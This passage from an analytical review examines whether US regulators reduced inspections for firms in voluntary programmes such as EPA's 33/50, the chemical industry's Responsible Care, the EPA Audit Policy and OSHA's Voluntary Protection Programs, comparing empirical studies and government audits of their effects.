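Selection effects could also bias the results, so Innes and Sam tested for them by estimating joining and inspection together. The *p*-values for a hidden link between the two were 0.57 for the number of inspections, 0.15 for the chance of an inspection and 0.83 for enforcement actions. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they treated membership as unrelated to any hidden trait that affects inspections. However, the test can miss a real correlation, and the value of 0.15 leaves some doubt. The equivalent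 test in the emissions equation did find a selection effect, and they corrected for it.

The researchers also could not compare each plant only with its own past, because the usual method does not work with yes-or-no outcomes. They assumed instead that lasting differences between plants were random. The inspection equation has no separate term for how members' plants differed from others before 1992. If members' plants had always attracted more inspections for reasons outside the data, the estimate of relief would be too low. If their owners joined after an unusually bad couple of years, inspections would have fallen anyway, and the estimate might include that fall.

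The timing counts against this last explanation. If inspections had simply been returning to normal after a bad spell in 1989 and 1990, most of the fall should have come by 1992. The estimates show almost no effect on inspections in 1992 and a sizeable one in 1993. Innes and Sam suggest that the EPA's technical help may have involved some extra oversight in the first year.

### Plants that never signed up themselves

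Innes and Sam count a plant as a member if its parent firm joined. The EPA also counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Vidovic and Khanna obtained data on which plants had made their own commitment. Of the 2,034 plants in their sample whose parent firms had joined, only 126 (about 6 percent) had made one.

The 126 plants had about 7 percent of the inspections in that group in 1990, so even if inspectors had stopped visiting them altogether, average inspections across member firms would have fallen by only about 7 percent. The two samples are not identical, but both consist of plants owned by listed companies. If the reductions that Innes and Sam estimate are real, inspectors must have been rewarding whole companies, including many plants that had promised nothing.

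That might be reasonable if the parent firm was improving all its plants. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) measures membership by parent firm, partly because practices can spread between plants and partly because the parent's decision is less likely to reflect hidden traits of any single plant. But if only the plants that signed up improved, inspectors were giving the others unearned relief. Comparing inspections at participating and non-participating plants within the same companies would help to settle this.

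### Whether members cut their pollution

The case for rewarding members depends on whether the programme achieved anything. Total releases reached the target of a 50 percent cut in 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their releases by 59.3 percent and non-members by 42.9 percent. But the large fall among non-members suggests that much of the reduction would have happened without the programme. Two of the programme's 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and firms had to phase them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The EPA had also just begun to publish each plant's toxic releases in its Toxics Release Inventory, which may have embarrassed some firms into cutting them.

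Researchers have disagreed about how much to credit the programme:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry. They put the reduction due to the programme at just under 19 percent, as Innes and Sam report.
- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 industry groups and attributed the fall in emissions to an independent trend.
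- Innes and Sam also allowed for changes over time, but they estimated a cumulative reduction of over 45 percent of members' average 1990 emissions.
- Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used data on which plants had taken part. They found that these plants cut their releases significantly faster than others, and that the effect looked weaker when they measured membership by firm.

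In their later study, Vidovic and Khanna also used plant-level data but came to the opposite conclusion. They compared plants that had made their own commitment with other plants whose parent firms had joined. From 1991 to 1995, the committed plants cut their releases by 46.3 percent and the others by 42.8 percent. After adjusting for differences between plants, they found no significant effect in two of their three main models and a significant reduction in the third. When they applied the method from an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study to their own data, taking part seemed to go with higher emissions, though only at the weak 10 percent level of significance.

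Vidovic and Khanna may underestimate the effect because of their comparison group. A company could join without naming specific plants, but it still had to make its cuts somewhere. Some of the plants they count as uncommitted may therefore have reduced their emissions because of the programme.

Innes and Sam estimate that between 70 and 85 percent of the reduction came in 1992, only a year after most of these firms joined. The programme may have worked quickly, but firms that had already planned reductions also had good reason to join. However, members do not seem to have joined just to take credit for earlier progress, since they cut their emissions by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, before the programme, compared with 35.5 percent for non-members.

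Studies agree more closely that members changed what they did with their waste. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* reports that members were 38 percent more likely than non-members to adopt practices that prevent pollution. McGuire and colleagues studied about 12,000 plants and found that members adopted more methods both for creating less waste and for dealing with it afterwards. The strongest effect was on treatment, the EPA's least preferred method, which destroys or stabilises chemicals after a plant has produced them.

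So members probably did something in return for lighter inspection, but it is unsettled whether their emissions fell more than they would have without the programme. If they did not, the indirect effect of 6.4 percent would disappear. The direct effect would remain, because it is estimated with emissions held constant, but the lighter inspection would be much harder to justify.

### Voluntary effort outside the programme

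Regulators could also reward firms for reducing pollution whether or not they join a programme. Decker found a link between lower toxic releases and fewer inspections, but only in chemicals and in pulp and paper. This is evidence of targeting rather than relief, though it makes the indirect effect in 33/50 more believable.

Decker argues that the lower releases indicate voluntary effort because most chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory are unregulated. Sam (2009), in *Impact of Government-Sponsored Pollution Prevention Practices on Environmental Compliance and Enforcement*, objects that air and water laws directly regulate some of them. A plant that released less may simply have been obeying the law.

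Sam also studied 43 voluntary practices for preventing pollution at 1,424 plants from 1991 to 2004. Plants that changed their operating procedures, for example by inspecting themselves for leaks, had fewer violations and faced fewer enforcement actions. Plants that changed their equipment also faced fewer enforcement actions, but did not have fewer violations. In the transport equipment industry, plants that adopted these practices had more violations and still faced fewer enforcement actions. Regulators seem to have rewarded visible effort in these cases, whether or not it reduced violations.

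Regulators might also inspect less where they offer more advice. Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, examined "compliance assistance", which includes site visits, workshops and guides to the rules. Unlike a voluntary programme, it does not require firms to promise anything. The study covers almost 350,000 producers of hazardous waste and relates their inspections in 2007 to the help federal and state agencies offered.

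Federal assistance made no measurable difference to inspections. In states with their own assistance programmes, inspectors were less likely to visit the smallest producers, which generate under 100 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, but more likely to visit those generating 100 to 1,000 kilograms. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, so either could easily be due to chance.

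The data also show only whether a state had an assistance programme, not which firms used it. Stafford took this information from state websites in 2010, three years after the inspections. State programmes had no significant effect on violations, so there is little sign that their advice made up for any missing inspections. Inspectors visited only about 2 percent of the smallest producers in 2007, so these firms had few inspections to lose.

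## Inspection records from the Responsible Care chemical programme

The EPA ran the 33/50 programme, so it had some reason to reward companies that made the programme look successful. OSHA has no such stake in Responsible Care, which the chemical industry's trade association runs. Regulatory relief is therefore less likely under Responsible Care than under 33/50, and would be harder to explain if it occurred.

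The association that later became the American Chemistry Council (ACC) adopted Responsible Care in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people, and the company had since had another leak at a plant in West Virginia. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the industry wanted to improve its image and expected stricter regulation. Chemical companies also had reason to worry about each other's accidents. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had begun to regulate itself. A company could have joined for these reasons without considering OSHA.

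ACC members must adopt Responsible Care, but joining the ACC is voluntary. Members promise to follow codes of practice in areas such as process safety, pollution prevention and emergency response. At first, members certified their own compliance. In 1996 the ACC added reviews by other companies in the industry, but the reviewers did not look for legal violations or measure emissions.

Outsiders had trouble finding out whether members kept their promises. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that members are supposed to make public. About 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In a repeat test in 1998, only a quarter of plants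 were willing and able to supply the information. The American Chemistry Council (ACC) had never expelled a member for breaking its commitments.

From 2005, the ACC required members to be certified by an outside auditor. Accredited auditing firms visit a member's headquarters and some of its plants, and members have to renew the certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for managing safety and pollution and can show progress, but they do not require any particular level of accidents or emissions.

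The ACC made this change partly because laws and regulations covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. A company that did everything it had promised was therefore mostly doing what the law already required. This makes membership a more useful sign of compliance for inspectors, provided that members keep their promises.

### What Li and Khanna found

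Li and Khanna compared OSHA's inspections of Responsible Care members and non-members. They relied mainly on planned inspections because current accidents and complaints do not trigger these. Members with larger plants, for example, will probably get more complaint inspections whatever OSHA thinks of Responsible Care, because they have more workers who might complain.

Li and Khanna found what they call strong evidence that Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections. They describe those inspections as only "possibly more lenient". Membership did not lower the overall chance of an inspection, but planned inspections are stricter than the other types, so they conclude that members received significantly less attention from OSHA.

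Heavily inspected companies may have been keener to join, which would hide some of the relief. Li and Khanna (2016), in *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, an earlier version of the study, correct for this with a method called a control function. It uses two equations:

- The first predicts which firms are members from their other traits. Suppose it gives a firm a 70 percent chance of membership. If the firm is a member, the unexplained part, or residual, is 0.3. If it is not, the residual is −0.7.
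- The second explains inspections, using both membership and the residual from the first equation. The residual stands in for any hidden reason the firm had to join or stay out, so the membership term should capture only what membership itself does.

For this to work well, at least one trait in the first equation must affect joining but not directly affect inspections, and such traits are hard to find. In their accident study, Li and colleagues used traits of the parent company, such as how many plants it owned and whether its shares were publicly traded. These probably have little direct effect on accidents at any one plant. They would be harder to defend in a study of inspections, because inspectors may well treat a plant differently if it belongs to a large listed company.

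Little evidence suggests that frequent inspections drove chemical companies into Responsible Care, the way they seem to have driven firms into 33/50. In a 2017 appendix to their later accident study, Li and colleagues report that plants with more OSHA inspections in earlier years were, if anything, less likely to belong to a member company, though the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Many of the companies had joined long before, so the result could also reflect regulatory relief, with membership leading to fewer inspections.

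### How members can lose planned visits but not inspections

Most of OSHA's visits to a plant may be triggered, in which case even a large cut in planned visits would barely change the total. In Li and colleagues' data on 1,460 chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, inspectors made roughly 9 visits a year per 100 member plants and 8 per 100 non-member plants. The table below shows yearly visits per 1,000 plants, with each visit to a different plant. The split between planned and triggered visits is invented, but the totals in the first three rows are about the right size.

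| | Planned | Triggered | Total | Planned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 20 | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| Members with fewer planned visits | 14 | 70 | 84 | 17% |
| Members with fewer planned and more triggered visits | 14 | 76 | 90 | 16% |
| Members with more triggered visits only | 20 | 100 | 120 | 17% |

In the second row, OSHA has cut planned visits by 30 percent, but the total falls by only 7 percent, which a study could easily miss. With 6,812 yearly records of member plants and 14,929 of others, as Li and colleagues had, the fall in the total would be about 1.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), and researchers usually want a ratio of about 2. The fall in the planned share would be nearly 3 times its standard error. The study would therefore find fewer planned inspections but no significant change in the overall chance of an inspection, as Li and Khanna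 did.

In the third row, members get fewer planned visits than non-members but more triggered ones, so each group gets 90 visits in total. This could happen because members' plants are larger, or because hazards that a planned visit would have caught later lead to complaints and accidents. The members still get less scrutiny. If a planned visit takes 40 hours and a triggered one takes 15, inspectors spend 1,700 hours at members' plants and 1,850 at non-members'.

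The last row is a bigger problem for Li and Khanna's interpretation. OSHA grants no relief there, but the planned share falls as far as in the second row. The two rows differ in total inspections, which in the last row are a third higher than for non-members. Li and Khanna found that membership did not lower the overall chance of an inspection, which is compatible with no change or with some increase. The planned share is therefore convincing evidence of relief only when combined with the number of planned visits per plant.

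### Whether OSHA was favouring members

Members may have had fewer planned visits only because inspectors normally target plants that report more injuries, and members reported fewer. The accident records do not suggest that members had much better safety histories. In the data from Li and colleagues, 0.81 percent of member plants had a serious accident in an average year, compared with 0.64 percent of other plants. These figures count only accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital, so members could still have had fewer ordinary injuries.

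OSHA would also have to know who the members were. The ACC listed certified companies on its website, where the researchers found them in 2012, but it refused repeated requests for membership records from 2002 to 2004. Inspectors may often have learned of a plant's membership only when they arrived. By then it was too late to cancel the visit, but they could still have made it shorter or less strict.

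OSHA has since adopted a procedure that leaves less room for favouritism. Under its 2011 national programme, it chose sites at random from a list of workplaces likely to hold highly hazardous chemicals, according to ISHN's *OSHA issues new national emphasis program for chemical facilities*. OSHA later replaced that programme with one covering all its regions. If plants are chosen at random, OSHA can favour members only by leaving them off the list or inspecting them less thoroughly.

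### Whether members had fewer accidents

OSHA could reasonably inspect members less if they were safer. The best evidence that they were comes from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study of 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, the programme's early years. To deal with selection effects, they used the pressure that pollution regulators put on each firm, which could push it to join but should not affect accidents at its plants. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they compared members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

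The smaller figure is more plausible. The study also estimates that, for every 100 plants, membership prevented 5.75 accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes. These are a subset of all accidents, so they cannot have fallen by more than the total unless other accidents rose. The average rate in the later data from Li and colleagues was only 0.69 accidents per 100 plants.

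Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped only in its early years, or that other chemical companies later caught up. The raw rates are not enough to determine whether membership reduced accidents, because members' plants were larger and would have had more accidents for that reason alone.

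They also tested whether outside certification made members safer, by comparing the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other plants. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the yearly chance of an accident, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is very imprecise because the data set has only 150 accidents, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.44 points to a rise of 0.62. Members' average rate was 0.81 percent, so certification could have cut their accidents in half without the study detecting it.

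The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), narrowed the sample to 1,136 plants and again found no significant effect. The appendix reports none on injuries or hospitalisations either. When Li and colleagues estimated the effect of membership separately for each period, members seemed to have fewer accidents from 2005 to 2010, but this was significant only at the 10 percent level, and there was no significant effect before that.

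Regulatory relief could itself make members less safe. In the 2014 study, each inspection in the previous two to five years was associated with a 0.63 percentage point lower chance of an accident at a plant. That estimate is almost as large as the average yearly risk and is probably too high. Accidents trigger inspections, and because serious accidents are so rare, a plant that has just had one will usually go several years without another. The inspection then seems to have prevented accidents that were unlikely anyway.

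### Whether members polluted less

OSHA does not enforce pollution law, so a plant's emissions give it no direct reason to inspect the plant more or less often. Emissions do help show whether members kept their promises, and King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members tended to pollute more than other firms in the industry. They argue that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can enjoy the benefits of membership without doing what it requires.

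Members might already have polluted more before they joined, in which case the programme would not be the cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by following 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and using the traits of a firm's other plants to correct for its decision to join. Even so, joining seemed to increase a plant's pollution relative to non-members. The same two researchers therefore attribute both fewer accidents and more pollution to Responsible Care over the same years. Companies may have put more effort into safety because accidents are costly to them, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

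Outside certification does not seem to have reduced members' emissions much. Vidovic and colleagues studied 935 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that members released more than non-members throughout, although emissions fell in both groups. Certification appeared to reduce emissions measured in pounds, but the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. The average effect was not significant when they used logarithms, which give less weight to the largest polluters. There were signs of a reduction in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed several years to work. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covers 821 plants and finds no discernible effect on average.

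## Inspection records of firms that report their own violations

Unlike 33/50 and Responsible Care, the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy requires participating firms to admit violations. The agency reduces the penalty for a violation if the firm finds, reports and corrects it. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations this way between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short.

### What the EPA offers

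An EPA penalty has two parts. One takes back whatever the firm gained by breaking the law, and the other, called the gravity part, is punishment. The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity part. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists nine conditions for avoiding it completely:

- The firm finds the violation through an environmental audit or a similar system of self-checks.
- No law, permit or settlement already required the check that found it.
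- The firm reports it within 21 days (10 days until 2000).
- The report comes before any notice of an inspection, investigation or lawsuit.
- The firm corrects the violation within 60 days, unless there are technical obstacles, and repairs any harm.
- It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
- No closely related violation has occurred at the same facility in the past three years, or at the parent company's other facilities in the past five.
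- The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger and did not breach an order or settlement.
- The firm cooperates with the EPA.

A firm that meets every condition except the first still avoids 75 percent of the gravity part.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, work out when disclosure pays. Let *F* be the full fine, *x* the gravity part as a share of it, and *p* the chance that the EPA would find the violation by itself. A firm that discloses pays *F*(1 − *x*), and a firm that keeps quiet expects to pay *pF*. Disclosure is cheaper when

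*x* > 1 − *p*

The telephone company GTE, for instance, had failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at its sites. The gravity part of the fine, which disclosure could eliminate, was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total, so disclosure was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than a 2 percent chance of being caught. If disclosure had reduced the gravity part by only 75 percent, that threshold would have been about 27 percent.

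The EPA does not promise fewer inspections to firms that report their own violations. When a commenter on an early version of its audit policy asked for audits to count in enforcement decisions, the agency replied that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Its 1997 guidance let staff give a lower inspection priority to a facility known to audit itself, but did not require them to. EPA staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat one as a "red flag". Of the inspectors they spoke to, one said he or she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, and another would be more suspicious. Disclosure could therefore have led to more inspections rather than fewer.

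### How inspections changed after disclosure

Toffel and Short studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed its own violations with others in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 688 facilities that disclosed and 19,298 that had not. They compared how inspections changed at each facility from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, so lasting differences between facilities, such as location, could not affect the result.

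The matching also accounts for the fact that inspections tend to fall after an unusually busy period. The matched plants went through the same busy period without disclosing violations, so their inspections should fall for the same reason.

After disclosing, facilities had 17 percent fewer inspections than expected from the comparison group. The average facility in the sample had 0.64 inspections a year, so this amounts to about one fewer visit every nine years. In a 2007 draft, Toffel and Short found a fall of 6 percent when they compared disclosers with all other facilities, but 20 or 21 percent when they compared them with matched facilities. These estimates all show a fall in inspections, but its size depends heavily on the comparison group.

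Ordinary targeting may explain some of the 17 percent, because the estimate accounts for past violations and enforcement actions but not for changes in a plant's accidental pollution, which also fell after disclosure.

### Why a clean record mattered

Inspections fell by 23 percent at facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before. There was no detectable fall at facilities with a worse record, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

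Toffel and Short attribute this to the ambiguity of a disclosure, which both admits a violation and signals cooperation. Psychological research suggests that people interpret ambiguous information in ways that confirm what they already believe. An inspector may therefore see a disclosure as a sign of diligence at a plant with a clean record, but as one more problem at a plant with recent violations. A simpler possible explanation is that inspectors have to return to plants with recent violations to check that the plants have fixed them, regardless of what they disclose.

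Inspectors seem to have relaxed where it was safest. Toffel and Short counted "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. These fell by 20 percent after disclosure, or about 0.35 a year, from an average of 1.7 across the sample before the disclosure year. They fell by 23 percent at facilities with clean records and by a statistically insignificant 7 percent at the others. The difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weaker evidence than for the difference in inspections.

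These figures come from the plants' own reports, and the category also covers clean-up work and natural disasters. But the figures do not depend on an inspector's attitude.

The other measure of improvement is the share of inspections that find no violation. In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short report that inspections in the five years after disclosure were more than twice as likely to find none. Because about 85 percent of all inspections found no violation, this must refer to the odds, and doubling the odds would raise a rate of 85 percent to about 92 percent. The improvement could be real, but Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors who think well of a firm may also cite it less readily.

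In the version they published in 2011, Toffel and Short report improvements in both compliance and environmental performance, and conclude that the relief was warranted. It is hard to tell whether disclosure caused these improvements, because a company that appoints a better environmental manager, for example, might both disclose more violations and have fewer accidents. The cause matters for deciding whether to expand the Audit Policy, but less for deciding where to send inspectors, since a disclosure that predicts better behaviour is useful to an inspector whatever the cause.

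The U.S. Department of Labor's *What is the evidence on targeted or remote compliance assistance and enforcement* (2020) calls the evidence on self-monitoring programmes mixed, citing studies that found no improvement in several industries. It also cites later work by Short and Toffel, which found that the Audit Policy improved compliance most at firms under heavy surveillance.

### What firms chose to disclose

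Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those in the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, but 17 percent of those the EPA found through its standard procedures. The EPA's proposed fine, before any reduction for disclosure, averaged $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in an ordinary administrative case.

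A few large cases account for much of the total. GTE alone disclosed 600 violations, of which 511 concerned its batteries and the rest were missing plans for preventing diesel spills. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, so that large cases weighed no more than small ones, more than 70 percent still concerned reporting.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* also finds that companies tended to use the policy for reporting violations. It compares 551 companies that disclosed between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had been caught breaking environmental law. Unlike most other research, it finds no evidence that inspections encourage disclosure. This may be because the companies in the comparison group had all been caught, so regulators had presumably been watching them.

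Several innocent reasons could explain why firms disclose minor violations. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. It also cuts fines by the largest share when the gravity part is large relative to what the firm gained, which is probably the case for an unfiled form but not for missing pollution controls. Paperwork violations may also be easier to find, and admitting to illegal emissions can help private parties sue.

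Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the possibility of a "red herring", in which a firm reports a trivial violation to distract the EPA from a serious one. They could not test this because their data cover only the violations that firms disclosed.

The pattern weakens disclosure as a signal. Toffel and Short consider it more demanding than most signals because a firm has to run an audit system and risk attracting the regulator's attention. But a firm can get the 75 percent reduction without an audit system, and GTE paid only about $52,000 for violations at hundreds of sites. The risk of attention should make the signal informative by deterring firms with more to hide, but that risk disappears if firms learn that inspectors visit disclosers less. Disclosure therefore becomes easier to fake as the EPA rewards it more reliably.

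Denying relief to plants with poor records helps, but it doesn't exclude serious violators that inspectors have never caught. The fall in accidental releases suggests that most disclosers in Toffel and Short's sample were not such violators. If relief became official policy, more such violators might disclose.

### Stafford's larger estimate

Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities regulated under hazardous waste law, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection in 2002 by an average of about four-fifths. This is far more than Toffel and Short found, and Stafford also reached a different conclusion about past records:

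| | Clean Air Act (Toffel and Short) | Hazardous waste law (Stafford) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities that disclosed | 688 | 325 |
| Period after disclosure | Up to five years | One year |
| Change in inspections overall | 17% fewer visits | Chance of a visit down by about 80% |
| Clean past record | 23% fewer visits | Chance falls from 1.57% to 0.12% |
| Poor past record | No detectable change | Chance falls from 15.33% to 0.08% |

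The hazardous waste figures for each type of record are for a representative facility. Stafford concludes that facilities with poor records gained more, which is true in percentage points because facilities with clean records had few inspections to begin with. The proportional reductions differ much less, with the chance of a visit falling by 92 percent for one group and over 99 percent for the other.

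The large benefit for facilities with poor records fits Stafford's version of Harrington's scheme, although under that version, firms already in the lenient group would not benefit. Stafford suggests that regulators may use a range of inspection rates, which would allow any facility to move to a lower one.

The size of the effect is less certain. Like Innes and Sam, Stafford tested for unobserved traits, and found that the traits that made facilities more likely to disclose violations also seemed to make inspections more likely. Correcting for this makes the estimated relief larger. The correction assumes that state laws giving firms immunity from civil penalties for violations they disclose encourage disclosure but do not otherwise affect inspections.

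This assumption is questionable. Many states adopted immunity together with audit privilege, which keeps a firm's audit documents out of court. Pfaff and Sanchirico list 20 states that had both laws in August 2001, five that had only privilege and one that had only immunity. Stafford controls for privilege and finds fewer inspections in states that have it. Separating the effects of the two laws therefore depends largely on the few states that had only one of them. The estimate for the largest waste producers alone is also significant only at the 10 percent level.

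Timing could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Suppose a disclosure reduces inspections by 80 percent in the first year and has no effect in the next four. The average reduction over five years is then 16 percent, close to Toffel and Short's 17 percent. Estimating the effect separately for each year after disclosure would test this.

It would not explain why facilities with poor records benefited in one study but not in the other. Air and hazardous waste inspectors may follow different practices. Toffel and Short's estimate of the size of the relief is safer to rely on, because it compares changes at closely matched facilities and does not depend on an assumption about state laws.

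### Disclosure compared with a pledge

The regulator learns from a disclosure which plant had a problem, when the firm found it and whether the firm fixed it. Membership of 33/50 gave inspectors much less information, since most plants owned by member companies had made no commitment of their own. Reducing inspections after a disclosure is therefore closer to targeting than reducing them because a firm joined a programme.

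Firms that admitted a violation and corrected it do not seem to have received much more relief than firms that joined 33/50, which only required a pledge that the EPA could not enforce. Innes and Sam's estimates for 33/50 average about 19 percent fewer inspections, also under the Clean Air Act, although that figure depends heavily on their control variables.

It is also unclear how air inspectors would have learned of the disclosures. Only 0.2 percent of the violations in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data fell under the Clean Air Act, while 72 percent fell under a law on reporting hazardous chemicals. Stafford notes that each EPA programme carries out its own enforcement. Either air inspectors heard about the disclosures from other programmes, or they were responding to something else that changed at these plants at about the same time. Comparing inspections after air-related disclosures with inspections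 after other kinds would help to distinguish these explanations.

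## Audits of programmes that exempt members by rule

OSHA exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) from planned inspections, so *p*(*x*, 1) in the earlier notation is zero. The most detailed evidence on whether they deserve this relief comes from two government audits published in 2009 and 2013.

### How a worksite joins and stays in

OSHA started VPP in 1982 to recognise worksites that manage safety exceptionally well. Almost all members are at the main level, called Star. The current rules, in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), took effect in June 2026.

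An applicant describes its safety system to OSHA and agrees to let the agency review it. For Star, the system must have worked effectively for at least a year. The site's three-year injury rates must also be below its industry's national average for at least one of the three latest years on record. OSHA turns away sites with an open investigation, a contested citation or a confirmed willful violation in the past 60 months. If the workers have a union, it must not oppose the application.

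Within six months of accepting an application, OSHA sends a team to evaluate the site. The visit usually lasts about four days and involves three to five OSHA staff, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Trained volunteers from other member companies may join them. The team reads records, interviews workers and managers, walks through the site and recalculates its injury rates. The site has up to 90 days to correct any hazards, and the head of OSHA then decides whether to approve it.

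After approval, the site is exempt from planned inspections while it remains a member, unless it chooses to stay on the inspection list. Every February, it sends OSHA its injury figures and an evaluation of its own safety system. OSHA returns to re-evaluate a Star site every three to five years.

OSHA still inspects a member after any work-related death, accident that puts three or more workers in hospital, or formal complaint. It also follows up referrals, some less formal complaints and some reports of severe injuries.

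When a site no longer qualifies, OSHA normally asks it to withdraw and removes it only if it refuses. The site has 30 days to appeal. A site that OSHA removes over a death or another enforcement problem must wait three years to reapply, but one that withdraws to avoid removal can reapply a year after its case closes. Most sites facing removal therefore have good reason to withdraw, so the number of formal removals understates how many members OSHA has pushed out.

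### What the exemption is worth

A planned inspection can end in a fine, but a VPP evaluation almost never does, because OSHA schedules it with the company and OSHA's staff on the evaluation team do not act as enforcers. Enforcement staff can use what the team learns only if the site refuses to correct a hazard, the team recommends action and the head of OSHA agrees. In the deterrence condition, the fine *F* is therefore zero for any hazard that the team finds and the site then corrects.

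However, OSHA visits members far more often than it visits most employers, so VPP may use more staff time than it saves. Suppose a site would otherwise have a 5 percent chance each year of a planned inspection that takes five staff-days. Exempting it saves a quarter of a staff-day a year. If three OSHA staff spend four days evaluating the site every five years, the evaluations take 2.4 staff-days a year. This is quite different from the economic models in which a regulator grants relief to save money.

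The exemption matters most for members whose safety has deteriorated. OSHA usually targets inspections by injury figures, so a member with few injuries would probably not have had a planned inspection anyway. A member whose injuries have risen well above the industry average would be a likely target outside the programme. Where OSHA picks sites at random, as it has done with chemical plants, the exemption matters about as much for a safe plant as for a dangerous one.

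### Deaths and serious violations at member sites

GAO looked at all 30 member sites where OSHA's records showed a worker had died between January 2003 and August 2008, a total of 32 deaths. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to review a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in VPP. GAO found no record of this in the programme's files, so it interviewed the staff and read the inspection files.

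Five of the 30 sites had withdrawn. OSHA had put another five on conditional status for a year and let 17 continue until their next scheduled evaluation. It had not yet reviewed the other three because its investigations were still open. Three separate deaths had occurred at one of the 17. Another site kept its Star status despite ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious and one concerning discrepancies in its injury log.

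OSHA's response to the 32 deaths is more troubling than their number, which does not show that members were unusually dangerous. The deaths amount to fewer than six a year, in a programme that covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008, including those in programmes run by states. Even if only half of those workers were at the sites GAO considered, the death rate would be about 1.3 per 100,000 workers a year, compared with the rate of around 5 that GAO's national figures imply. The comparison is crude, because the national figure includes dangerous industries that are rare in VPP, and GAO found one site with a death that the regional offices had failed to report.

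Four years later, auditors found that OSHA was still letting most members with serious violations stay in VPP. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) identified 79 members that OSHA had cited for serious, repeat or willful violations between October 2008 and September 2012, after inspections prompted by deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals. By April 2013, 55 of the 79 remained with no change in status. OSHA had made or planned follow-up visits to only about a third of the 79. ISHN reported that Jordan Barab, then a senior OSHA official, also acknowledged that members with deaths and willful violations had been able to stay.

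OSHA replied to the inspector general that a policy it had issued in May 2013 would end the inconsistent treatment of these sites. Its current rules are stricter after a death. OSHA makes the site's membership inactive within 30 days, and if the death was work-related and led to citations, the regional office must either start removing the site or tell headquarters that it sees no need to. The regional administrator still decides how to respond to other citations, even willful ones, so many sites like the 55 could remain members today.

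### Members with high injury rates

Membership requires low injury rates, but both audits found members without them. GAO found that, in 2007, 12 percent of members had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One site had 10.0 injuries a year per 100 workers, against an industry average of 2.4. Another site's injury rate had been above average in each of the previous four years, and it was still a Star site.

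The inspector general found 157 members with above-average rates in fiscal year 2012, or 9 percent of the 1,834 members. Another 79 were cited for violations. In the auditors' view, these 236 members, or 13 percent, did not fully protect their workers. The table shows what happened to them.

| Problem | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate above average over three years | 108 | 75 went on a two-year plan to reduce injuries, 5 withdrew, and 28 had no documented action or should have been on a plan but were not |
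| Injury rate above average over two years | 49 | OSHA's rules required no action |
| Serious, repeat or willful violations | 79 | 55 stayed with no change, 22 left or faced removal, and 2 went on conditional status |

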